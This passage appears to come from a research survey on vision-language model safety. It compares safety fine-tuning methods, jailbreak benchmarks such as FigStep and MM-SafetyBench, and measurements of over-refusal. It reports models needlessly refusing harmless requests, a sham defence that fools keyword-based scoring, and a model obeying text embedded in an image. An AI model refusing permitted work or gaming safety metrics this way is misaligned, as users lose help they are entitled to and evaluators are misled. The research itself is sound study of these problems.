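|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.37 / 0.18 / 5.60 | 100 / 0 / 0.20 | 92.0 / 77.2 / 90.4 | 75.5 / 96.5 / 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.80 / 0.36 / 1.79 | 99.80 / 0 / 0 | 90.0 / 77.6 / 90.4 | 84.5 / 97.0 / 90.5 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51 / 0.18 / 3.57 | 99.60 / 0 / 3.20 | 95.2 / 84.4 / 89.2 | 41.5 / 93.0 / 67.0 |
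| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral-7B | 99.88 / 0.18 / 2.61 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 94.8 / 87.6 / 91.2 | 58.5 / 89.5 / 65.5 |

*Percentages reported by Wang and colleagues, in the order: no safety tuning / VLGuard / relabelled medical questions.*

Training on the relabelled questions closed most of the gap on both image tests in all four models. VLGuard still did better on MM-SafetyBench, but it led to more refusals of harmless questions on XSTest. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 90.4% of those questions after the medical training and 77.2% after VLGuard.

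Refusals of harmful text improved much less. LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe questions rose from 75.5% to 82.0%, well short of the 96.5% reached with VLGuard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety knowledge in the medical data. That is hard to reconcile with their main claim, that the language model's own judgement is intact and only its readiness to refuse needs restoring. If that were true, the model should be able to use the same judgement on plain text. Zong and colleagues measured a 90.5% refusal rate for Vicuna-7B on these questions, so the medical refusals recovered perhaps half of what was lost in image training.

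The tuned models' explanations are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. When asked how to buy something with cryptocurrency, alongside an image naming illegal drugs, LLaVA-1.5-7B apologised and then wrote that buying drugs is illegal. No training example had supplied this reason. But the model wrote it after the apology, so it shows only that the model could read the image, and something else may have caused the apology. Yi-VL-6B refused the same request and only advised the user to consult a professional.

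Wang and colleagues counted refusals by keyword matching, which is a particular weakness here because the medical training taught the models to apologise and then keep writing. An answer that apologised and then complied would have counted as safe. None of the printed examples does this, but there are only a few.

Keyword matching also inflates the starting figure. The judge model did not treat some topics as harmful, including government decisions, financial advice and health. Part of the drop from 96.37% to 5.60% therefore comes from refusing questions that many people would want a model to answer.

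### The base-rate argument

Wang and colleagues' strongest argument that the model's judgement of harm is intact rests on the share of refusals in its training data. Medical refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 training examples, or 28.57%. If the tuned model could not tell which requests were harmful and simply refused at that rate, its ASR on harmful requests would be 100% − 28.57%, or about 71%.

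Scores on ordinary tasks would fall too, since a refusal scores zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B would drop from 55.10% to 39.4% (55.10% × 0.7143) on VizWizQA, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, and from 69.46% to 49.6% on ScienceQA.

This did not happen. The attack success rate was 5.60% on MM-SafetyBench and 0.20% on FigStep, while accuracy was 55.92% on VizWizQA and 69.11% on ScienceQA. Almost all the refusals were on the harmful tests, so the model must have distinguished these from ordinary questions somehow.

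The argument rules out random refusal, but it does not show that the model was judging harm, because the harmful tests also look different from the ordinary examples. The 5,000 ordinary examples came from LLaVA's instruction data, which are mostly everyday questions about pictures. A FigStep image shows a typed heading above a numbered list with empty items, and many MM-SafetyBench images have a phrase printed along the bottom. A model that had learned to answer familiar kinds of input and refuse unfamiliar ones would produce similar results.

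Some of the refusals that Wang and colleagues present as successful defences fit this alternative rather well. The tuned models refused a FigStep image prompt for a list of indicators that suggest arthritis and an MM-SafetyBench prompt for the cause of a persistent headache and fever, both of which the test sets class as harmful. The 13B model described the headache image as "not appropriate for a public forum". The models might have reacted to the medical subject, which they had just learned to refuse, or to the odd format. It is least likely that they recognised harm. Testing them on harmless lists in FigStep's format, such as the ingredients of a cake, would help to separate these possibilities.

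The training data pose a further problem for this view. All 7,000 requests were ordinary or medical, and practically none were harmful. If training could only raise the general readiness b, the best fit would be a model that refused 28.57% of such requests, whether or not they were medical. But LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 99.9% of a sample from its instruction data, so training must have done more than restore a readiness to refuse. The model must have learned to tell the medical examples from the rest, which is easy because X-rays and microscope slides look very different from holiday photographs.

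Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which a question's subject did not indicate whether it should be refused. They paired refusals with questions from LLaVA's own instruction data, so the refused and answered examples came from the same source. The ASR fell again as the number of refusals rose, which supports a link between learning to refuse and refusing harmful requests. But the ASR stayed higher than with the medical data, and accuracy on ScienceQA dropped by around 15%, close to the 15% to 20% loss that would follow from their argument if the model had no knowledge of harm.

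### Where the unwanted refusals appear

The medical training made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to refuse some harmless requests with images. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 samples from each of three instruction sets. On two, both from the LLaVA project, the 7B model still answered 99.9% and 98.7%. On the third, MMInstruct, the share answered fell from 100% to 88.4% for the 7B model and to 85.9% for the 13B model. After training on VLGuard, both models answered at least 99%.

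They suspect that the image descriptions in LLaVA-Med are responsible. Many of the relabelled questions were requests to describe a picture, and MMInstruct contains similar requests. If so, the model had learned to refuse a type of task, much as the models in the "Share" experiments had learned to refuse questions that began with a particular word.

The choice between VLGuard and the medical data therefore looks different depending on the test:

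| Harmless requests refused by LLaVA-1.5-7B | After VLGuard | After relabelled medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (alarming wording, no image) | 22.8% | 9.6% |
| MMInstruct (requests with images) | 1.0% | 11.6% |

VLGuard's refusals respond to requests about crime and other harm, and training on them made the model more likely to refuse questions that sound dangerous. Training on the medical refusals had little effect on those questions but made the model more likely to refuse to describe images. In both cases, the model became over-prudent about requests similar in content to the refused examples, which agrees with what Xue and colleagues found in text-only models. The model trained on the medical data therefore scored well on XSTest partly because XSTest covers questions that sound dangerous, not requests to describe images.

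### How much depends on the proportion of refusals

To find out how many refusals a model needs, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B five times, each time combining a larger number of medical refusals with the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The attack success rate began to fall at a lower proportion of refusals on MM-SafetyBench than on FigStep. Both rates were close to zero when refusals made up 28.57% of the training data. Accuracy on VizWizQA and ScienceQA stayed near its original level throughout.

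They then tried much smaller proportions during the instruction stage itself, adding medical refusals equal to 2% or 5% of LLaVA's 665,000 examples.

| Refusal data for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share of training examples | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | close to 0% | 96.37% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Medical, during instruction tuning | 2% | 58.93% | 99.40% | 10.8% |
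| Medical, during instruction tuning | 5% | 60.12% | 99.80% | 8.8% |
| Medical, afterwards | 28.57% | 5.60% | 0.20% | 9.6% |
| VLGuard, afterwards | about 25% | 0.18% | 0% | 22.8% |
| VLGuard alone, afterwards | about 67% | 0.05% | 0% | 48.0% |

*Results reported by Wang and colleagues. The shares for VLGuard are approximate.*

Two per cent of the instruction data is about 13,000 examples, more than six times the number in the successful experiment, yet results on FigStep barely changed. Wang and colleagues infer that the proportion of refusals matters more than the number. That is plausible, but the training also differed in other ways. The instruction-stage runs updated all the weights of the language model for one pass through the data, while the later fine-tuning used LoRA, three passes and a learning rate ten times as high. Raising the proportion from 2% to 5% also brought no improvement,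 which is odd if the proportion is what matters.

Curated data do not seem to need to make up much of the training mix. Zong and colleagues' mixed recipe worked with VLGuard as only 0.3% of the instruction data. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the instruction data of their LLaMA-2 model, ASR fell from 96.4% to 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and from 97.6% to 0.0% on FigStep. These figures are not directly comparable, because they measured ASR with a judge model instead of keywords and LLaMA-2 Chat is a more cautious language model than Vicuna. Still, training on about 2,000 refusals of harmful requests brought ASR close to zero, which training on more than 30,000 refusals of medical questions did not do.

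This is the best evidence that the content of the refusals matters. When nearly all the other examples have normal answers, a model can fit the refusals with a narrow rule. For the medical data, a rule such as "refuse questions about scans" is enough, and it doesn't change how the model responds to FigStep. For VLGuard, even a narrow rule has to cover requests that are actually harmful. The readiness to refuse seems to spread to requests unlike the training examples only when refusals are common in the training data.

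At the other extreme, training a model to refuse harmless instructions can make it refuse everything, which gives it a perfect safety score even though it no longer distinguishes between requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, reworded to sound more suspicious. Every answer was a refusal, and the training included no ordinary data. When every refusal was the same sentence, the model's ASR on 520 harmful requests was zero, but it also gave that sentence in reply to all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test. With 154 different refusals, the ASR was again zero, and the model refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with 3.0% before training.

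### Whether the judgement of harm survives training on images

Experiments that involve no safety fine-tuning support the claim that safety is obscured rather than lost. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 malicious questions that it could answer without the accompanying picture. A judge model rated 1.91% of the answers as unsafe when LLaVA received only the text, 61.53% when it also received the picture, and 56.87% when the picture was blank. A blank image adds no information about the request, so the questions cannot explain the difference.

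They then corrected the model's internal state while it was running. For each question, they took the hidden states (the vectors that the network computes at each layer) for the text alone, hₜ, and for the text with a blank image, h_c. The difference estimates how far the mere presence of an image moves the model away from its usual state for text. Adding it back to the state for the original input, hₒ, gives

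h* = hₒ + α(hₜ − h_c)

where α sets the strength of the correction. This brought the unsafe rate down to 3.15% without changing any weights. Whatever the model needs in order to refuse these questions must therefore still be there. The result speaks only for harm that is visible in the text, however, and the usefulness tests that accompany it measure the quality of answers and do not count refusals of harmless requests.

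Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, agree that the language model keeps its ability to refuse but disagree about what the image does. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to predict whether a request was safe. The probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers when captions replaced the images, but only about 65% accurate with real images. Probes trained on text classified about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

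Wang and colleagues believe that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. According to Zou and colleagues, the image makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a safe one. If Zou and colleagues are right, images shrink the difference in h in the formula above as well as lowering b. This matters in practice because raising b in a model that can barely separate harmful from harmless requests will cause a great deal of over-prudence.

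The probes are inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a network uses in a more complicated way, and these probes used only the last token of the input. But the 65% result makes it hard to say confidently that the model distinguishes harmful requests with images from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues show that image training also affects how models respond to text-only requests. Even after they used automatic filters to remove unsafe text and pictures from the instruction data, training raised LLaMA-2 Chat's average ASR on text from 10.4% to 54.4%. A compliance bias that applied only to images would not have changed this figure. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%. A lower general readiness to refuse would reduce both kinds of refusal, so these results favour a broader version of Wang and colleagues' view.

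Their model's recovery also looks like a restoration in some respects, because its old over-prudence returned along with its safety. After separate training on VLGuard, it refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, close to the 68.0% refused by the original LLaMA-2 Chat. Safety training can also push refusals above the original level. After Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard alone, it refused more than twice as many of these questions as Vicuna had.

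Compliance bias seems to be weaker in many newer models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested ten VLMs on openly harmful text, both alone and with different images attached. Five of them refused more than 90% of these requests in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still showed the older pattern, with refusals falling from 90.7% for text alone to 76.9% with a harmful image. In Qwen3-VL-2B, any image, even a blank one, raised refusals from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%, so that model has no compliance bias for a developer to correct by adding harmless refusals.

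### Harmless data without any refusals

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, found that training data with no refusals can improve safety a good deal, which suggests that safety does not depend mainly on the proportion of refusals in the data. They generated 700 menacing pictures, with warning signs, surveillance cameras and dark laboratories, and wrote 4,200 neutral questions about them, such as what the picture shows. The training answers were factual descriptions of the scenes.

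The neutral training lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and requests from SPA-VL, from 68.71% to 23.76%. VLGuard lowered it to 23.97% in the same study. The model refused 1.82% of harmless requests after the neutral training and 12.65% after VLGuard. For the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B, the neutral training lowered the ASR from 38.77% to 14.18%. This model refused 2.62% of harmless requests after the neutral training, compared with 8.95% after VLGuard.

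Yang and colleagues believe that repeated exposure to threatening scenes makes the model more vigilant. They report that an internal feature became more active after training, and that adding it to the original model lowered the attack success rate. Training on equally neutral questions about peaceful scenes would show how much of the effect comes from the threat in the pictures.

Compliance bias cannot easily account for these results, because all 4,200 examples rewarded the model for answering a question about an image, which by Wang and colleagues' reasoning should have strengthened its habit of answering. On FigStep, the neutral data greatly reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR, from 78.40% to 14.20%, even though it contained no refusals to imitate. A defender of the compliance-bias view could reply that VLGuard reduced the ASR further, to 8.80%.

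## The view that the apparent safety is general over-caution

Guo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that defended VLMs have become over-cautious about requests in general, so their low attack success rates (ASRs) are a poor guide to how well they handle harmful ones. They start from the paradox that simple attacks, such as writing a harmful request into an image, get past most VLMs, yet equally simple defences bring the ASR on the same tests close to zero.

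Wang and colleagues expect the model to keep answering most harmless requests after safety fine-tuning because it can still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues doubt that it can recognise harm once an image is present. If they are right, an attack success rate near zero must come with many refusals of harmless requests.

### Low attack rates at little cost

VLGuard is one of Guo and colleagues' two examples of an easy defence. The other, AdaShield, adds a protective instruction to the prompt without changing any weights. In published results that they reproduce, AdaShield lowered the ASR of MiniGPT-v2-13B from 95.71% to 0% on FigStep and from 65.75% to 0% on MM-SafetyBench. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the ASR fell from 70.47% to 10.47% and from 75.75% to 15.22% on the same two benchmarks, respectively.

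An instruction can hardly teach a model anything new about harm. Either the models could already recognise harm and the instruction prompted them to act on it, or it made them refuse almost any request. To find out which, Guo and colleagues asked defended models to caption safe images and answer harmless text questions. Refusals rose in both cases.

They also had GPT-4o compare answers to VLGuard's own harmless requests. LLaVA-1.5 did significantly worse after post-hoc tuning, even though that tuning used the same dataset. Refusals probably explain just part of this, since Chen and colleagues found that the post-hoc 7B model refused only 2.69% of these requests. The rest may come from shorter or less helpful answers.

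Some of the caution may come from VLGuard's labels. Guo and colleagues found that the requests it labels harmful include one asking for the brand of the alcohol in a picture and whether it is expensive, and another asking who the actors in a picture are. The language model Llama 3.1 classified both as safe. Elsewhere, VLGuard trains models to answer a question about a brand of beer, so a model trained on both alcohol examples may treat such questions inconsistently.

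As evidence that images blur the distinction between safe and unsafe instructions, Guo and colleagues plotted the models' internal features. In the original language models, the two kinds of instruction formed clearly separate groups. In the VLMs, the groups stayed mostly separate when the input was text alone but merged when it included an image. The merging is weak evidence because they averaged the features over text and image tokens together, and the safe and unsafe instructions came with the same images. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, so with a 20-token question the shared image supplies about 97% of the average. The two groups would therefore look alike even if the model kept them well apart in its text tokens.

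### A sham defence

Guo and colleagues also built a defence that scores well without making a model safer. They told three VLMs to say "I'm sorry" after every answer. The attack success rate on FigStep, measured by keyword matching, fell to about zero for all three, from 65.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 50.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and 45.8% for InternVL2-8B.

The same instruction raised the measured refusal rate on MM-Vet, a general test with only harmless questions, from 0% to nearly 100%. The models were still answering, but keyword matching counted many of their correct answers as refusals. Accuracy dropped slightly for InternVL2 and modestly for the two LLaVA models.

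The sham defence shows that a low keyword-based ASR is not sufficient evidence that a defence works. It does not make VLGuard's results an artefact, because Lee and colleagues used a judge model to measure the near-zero ASRs they found after training on VLGuard.

Keyword matching can also make a safe model look unsafe. Guo and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-14B to screen VLGuard's harmful requests about safe images, first from the text alone and then with a caption of the image. Adding the caption seemed to raise the model's attack success rate from 11.1% to 79.9%. When they read the answers, they found that the model often declined in words missing from the keyword list.

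Counts of over-prudence can be too high because helpful answers can be mistaken for refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes that VLGuard's list of refusal phrases includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", which can all occur in a helpful answer. The paper therefore treats benign refusal rates based on this list as upper bounds.

To measure how far keyword matching and a judge model agree, Guo and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

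κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports a successful attack. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Across models and datasets, most values were close to zero or negative.

Kappa can overstate the disagreement when nearly all answers fall into one class. If each method counts 95 of 100 answers as successful attacks and they agree on 90, then pₒ is 0.90, pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and κ is about −0.05. Untuned VLMs answer most of MM-SafetyBench's requests, so this could explain some of the low values there. The effect matters less on FigStep, where several of the models had ASRs near 50%. A defence that looks strong under one method may still look weak under the other.

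### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate two changes that can lower a model's attack success rate (ASR). One is a threshold shift, which they call a "safety shift", and the other is an improvement in the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow the same curve with a higher mean.

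| Invented example | Mean score, harmful requests | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| After a threshold shift | 2 | 0.4 | 94.5% | 34.5% |
| After better discrimination | 4.6 | 3 | 94.5% | 0.1% |

Shifting the threshold and improving discrimination both cut the ASR from 84.1% to 5.5%, but only improving discrimination raises the AUROC, from 0.92 to above 0.99. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

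Long and colleagues looked for these changes in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They asked the model whether it would refuse or comply with each request and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing. For each defence, they calculated how much the mean probability changed for harmful and for harmless requests, and how much the distance between the two distributions changed.

| Defence for LLaVA-1.5-13B | Mean refusal probability, harmless | Mean refusal probability, harmful | Distance |
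|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Caption in place of the image | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

*Results reported by Long and colleagues on MM-SafetyBench.*

Fine-tuning raised the mean by 0.07 for harmless requests and 0.09 for harmful ones, so most of its effect was common to both. Replacing the image with a caption raised the mean only for harmful requests, which is what should happen if the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

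The fine-tuning in this comparison appears to have used answers from SPA-VL, which contains few outright refusals, so the comparison provides little evidence about VLGuard. A model's prediction about itself can also differ from its behavior. The undefended model gave harmful requests an average refusal probability of 0.60 but refused only 10% of them when it had to answer.

### Harmless requests that look risky

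Ordinary questions about photographs are too easy to reveal much over-prudence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, therefore collected 300 harmless requests with images that might alarm a model, 100 of each of these kinds:

- Exaggerated risk: something in the picture looks dangerous but is not, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit.
- Negated harm: the picture shows something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence.
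- Counterintuitive interpretation: the request is harmful only on an absurd reading. A picture shows a girl holding a parrot, and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

Language models suggested the scenarios, and the researchers removed any that were unnatural or harmful. Five crowd workers then rated each remaining request. For 9% of the requests, a majority of the workers thought an AI could not answer without providing harmful content, so refusing a few of the 300 would not necessarily be a mistake.

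By human count, the website version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76.33% of the requests and Gemini Advanced refused 63.67%. GPT-4o refused 8% through its API, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 6.67%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 30.67% through its API, so the model's weights cannot fully explain the higher rate on the website. Li and colleagues suspect that the websites add stricter policies and filters.

They also made a harmful version of each scenario by adding explicit malice. Models that refused more of the harmful versions tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too, as a threshold shift would produce. But the 20 models came from many developers and differed in far more than their safety training, so this is only a correlation.

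Tests of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 refused requests suggest that the models were often too cautious even when they understood the request. About 35% of their image descriptions were wrong, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one. In the exaggerated-risk group, the models often stopped refusing when given an accurate description. They still refused most of the other requests after the researchers supplied both a correct description and the user's intention.

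### DUAL-Bench and the ideal answer

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) studies a case in which neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal seems right. The request is always "Describe the image", and the image contains a written instruction that is either harmful or harmless. The 1,200 harmful instructions cover 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and each has a harmless counterpart with a similar structure. Every image also has five altered versions, with changes such as rotation, a noisy background or another language, for a total of 14,400 images.

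Ren and colleagues consider a "safe completion" the best response to an image with harmful text. In a safe completion, the model describes the layout, font and background, warns that the text is dangerous, and does not repeat the harmful details. They tested 18 VLMs, the newest from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 families.

| Model | Refusals, harmless text | Refusals, harmful text | Safe completions, harmful text |
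|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

*Selected results reported by Ren and colleagues.*

The refusal column overlaps with the safe completions. The human baseline scores 100% on both, so an ideal answer also counts as a refusal. If every safe completion was counted as a refusal, about 1.6% of GPT-5-Nano's answers were unhelpful refusals, compared with roughly 70% of GPT-4.1's.

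GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the images with harmful text but only 0.6% of those with harmless text, so its refusals depended strongly on the content and do not suggest caution about everything. It mistakenly treated the text in an image as a reason to refuse to describe the image. In one error that Ren and colleagues examined, it tried to follow the written instruction instead of describing the image. A noisy background, which has nothing to do with harm, also raised its refusal rate on harmful text from 70% to 82%.

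### Over-prudence after safety tuning

Long and colleagues studied the effect of a particular training set, which neither benchmark's survey of commercial models can show. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, with and without 5,000 ordinary examples, and tested it on harmful and harmless requests from both MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench, harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench, harmless refused | MOSSBench, harmful refused | MOSSBench, harmless refused |
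|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 6% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| VLGuard alone | 100% | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | 97% | 57% | 76% | 42% |
| SPA-VL and ordinary data | 20% | 5% | 50% | 12% |

*Results from Long and colleagues, converted to refusal rates. All rows after the first use supervised fine-tuning.*

The best evidence for Guo and colleagues' view is that the VLGuard model, even with ordinary data included in its training, refused more than half of the harmless requests in one test and two fifths in the other. Wang and colleagues' model, trained with the same method, refused only 22.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, which are text-only.

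That difference between text and images also affects how to read Lee and colleagues' results. Mixing VLGuard into the instruction data of their LLaMA-2 model cut its average ASR on image tests from 96.2% to 3.1% and raised its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions by less than two percentage points. The small rise in refusals does not rule out over-prudence about images, because XSTest contains only text questions and the training had little effect on how the model handled text in general. Its ASR on text tests fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%.

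Training on VLGuard afterwards made the model far more over-prudent on XSTest and also damaged its ordinary performance. Accuracy on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, fell from 61.2% to 2.01%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model forgot what it had learned from the instruction data. But guessing would have scored far above 2%, so the model must largely have stopped giving answers in the expected form, perhaps because it was refusing. Its accuracy on another test, MMBench, fell only from 65.3% to 60.1%, so it was not refusing everything.

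Preference training had a similar drawback. Direct preference optimisation on SPA-VL lowered the average image attack success rate of a Tulu-2 model from 95.4% to 14.0%, but raised its XSTest refusals from 14.4% to 42.0%.

Safety fine-tuning can make newer models over-cautious too. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Rong and colleagues (2026) for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. Fine-tuning this model on VLGuard raised its refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

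Shayegani and colleagues' own training data caused much less over-refusal. They taught Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests, including requests to mark a person or object in a picture, and added harmless examples that the original model had answered correctly. Refusals on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, but refusals of harmless requests similar to the training data stayed at or below 3.7%. Inside the model, activity for harmful requests moved toward the pattern that accompanies refusals, while activity for harmless requests mostly stayed the same. A uniform shift would have moved both.

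### Whether the extra refusals are a fair price

A developer might accept all this and still prefer the tuned model, because refusing to describe a photograph wastes a user's time, whereas helping with a serious crime could lead to deaths. Ren and colleagues describe a similar tension, in which a company may not want its model to transcribe dangerous text from an image at all, but the user may need to know its contents, for instance to help someone who has written about harming themselves.

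How good the bargain is depends on the share of requests that are harmful, p. Let ΔH and ΔF be the increases in refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Safety tuning is then worthwhile if

p · ΔH · (cost of answering a harmful request) > (1 − p) · ΔF · (cost of refusing a harmless one)

For Long and colleagues' VLGuard model with ordinary data, ΔH is 0.91 and ΔF is 0.55 on MM-SafetyBench. If 1% of requests are harmful, answering a harmful request must be about 60 times as bad as refusing a harmless one for the tuning to do more good than harm. Many people would accept that ratio for requests about weapons but not for requests for financial advice. Real users' requests are also easier than the ones in these tests. If ΔF were only 0.023, the rise that Chen and colleagues measured on VLGuard's own harmless requests after post-hoc tuning, a ratio of about 2.5 would be enough.

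This argument justifies over-prudence only if a developer cannot get the same safety with fewer unnecessary refusals. To test this, one could adjust the untuned model's threshold until it refused as many harmful requests as the tuned model, then compare how often each refused harmless ones. A lower rate for the tuned model would mean that it had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better, while equal rates would mean that the training had only moved the threshold.

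Long and colleagues' figures are enough for a rough comparison of this kind. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the invented example, the untuned model's two refusal rates determine how far apart the curves are. That distance can then be used to calculate how many harmless requests the model would refuse at any other threshold.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Test | Harmful requests refused | Harmless refusals expected from a shift alone | Harmless refusals observed |
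|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard and ordinary data | MM-SafetyBench | 97% | 92% | 57% |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | MOSSBench | 76% | 46% | 42% |
| VLGuard alone | MOSSBench | 90% | 68% | 79% |
| SPA-VL and ordinary data | MOSSBench | 50% | 21% | 12% |

On MM-SafetyBench, the VLGuard model distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better than a lower refusal threshold alone would allow. On MOSSBench, it did about as well as the untuned model would have with a lower threshold, and it did worse when trained without ordinary data. MOSSBench's harmful requests are altered versions of its harmless ones, so the general look of a request helps a model less, although the labels may still leave some superficial cues.

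The estimates are rough because the untuned model refused so few requests. If its refusal rate for harmless MOSSBench requests were 2% or 4% instead of 3%, the expected 46% would become 39% or 51%. An error of that size could hide a small improvement, but not one as large as the gain on MM-SafetyBench.

Shayegani and colleagues provide a more direct comparison between two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that refused similar shares of harmful questions. They trained one on their full mixture and the other on the same mixture without the examples, harmful and harmless, that call for an answer in words. The second version refused about three to five percentage points more of the harmful questions in three tests, but it also refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, compared with 24.7% for the first.

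## The view that better data can teach models to tell harm from harmlessness

Several research groups accept that the usual safety fine-tuning makes VLMs over-prudent, but they blame the training examples. In safety datasets such as VLGuard, many different harmful requests get much the same apology, and few harmless requests resemble harmful ones. These groups argue that better examples would force a model to learn what makes a request harmful, so it could have a low ASR and still refuse few harmless requests.

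The best result for this view comes from reinforcement learning. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on about 3,000 examples, mostly relabeled requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL. The model's average safety score on three sets of harmful requests rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100, while its refusals of MOSSBench's harmless requests went from 21% to 20%. Training the same model on VLGuard, by contrast, sharply increased these refusals.

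Other methods in this group also cause far fewer needless refusals than VLGuard. But many of their gains over the untuned model look like a milder threshold shift.

### What the stock apology does

*Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026) splits refusals into a stock apology and a reason, and compares text-only models trained on the apology alone, the reason alone, or both. Each model learned from 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and only the wording of the refusals varied. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with apologies refused both a question about how to blow up a house and one about how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on reasons alone explained that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous, but gave instructions for the balloon.

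| Refusals in the training data | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 2% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Apology only | 3% | 2% | 52% | 56% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 40% |
| Generic reason | 3% | 2% | 34% | 40% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 20% | 28% |

Part of the improvement from dropping the apology is a threshold shift, since the ASR on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%. The bell-curve calculation applied earlier to Long and colleagues' figures suggests that a shift of this size would have lowered XSTest refusals only to about 41%, but they fell to 29%. The evidence of a gain beyond the shift is weaker for Mistral-7B, whose XSTest refusals fell from 51% to 25%, because a shift alone could have brought them to about 29%.

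The apology's meaning does not seem to be the main problem. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama refused 56% of XSTest's harmless questions, almost as many as with the apology. Using 15 different apologies reduced the refusal rate to 45%. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a fixed opening is an easy pattern to learn.

Another experiment made this link on purpose by adding the apology only to answers about requests containing one chosen word, roughly 51 of the 256. It tested the model on 50 harmless requests for each of five words. With the apology tied to "shoot", Llama answered 72% of the harmless requests containing that word, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone and 88% to 90% when the apology was tied to a different word. The corresponding drops were 10 points for "drug", 12 for "steal" and 6 (three requests) for "kill". Llama answered fewer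 harmless requests about money whichever word the apology was tied to.

This is close to the direct test that the "Share" experiments lacked. The experimenters made a word predict an apology in the training data, and the model became less willing to answer harmless requests containing that word. The result makes Chen and colleagues' explanation more credible, though it does not show that a VLM learns the same way.

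The effect also appears without training. With five demonstrations in the prompt, two of them safety examples, the base version of Llama refused 48% of XSTest's harmless questions when the safety examples contained apologies and reasons, and 19% when they contained only reasons. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 4% with the apologies and 6% without them.

### Stating a reason before refusing

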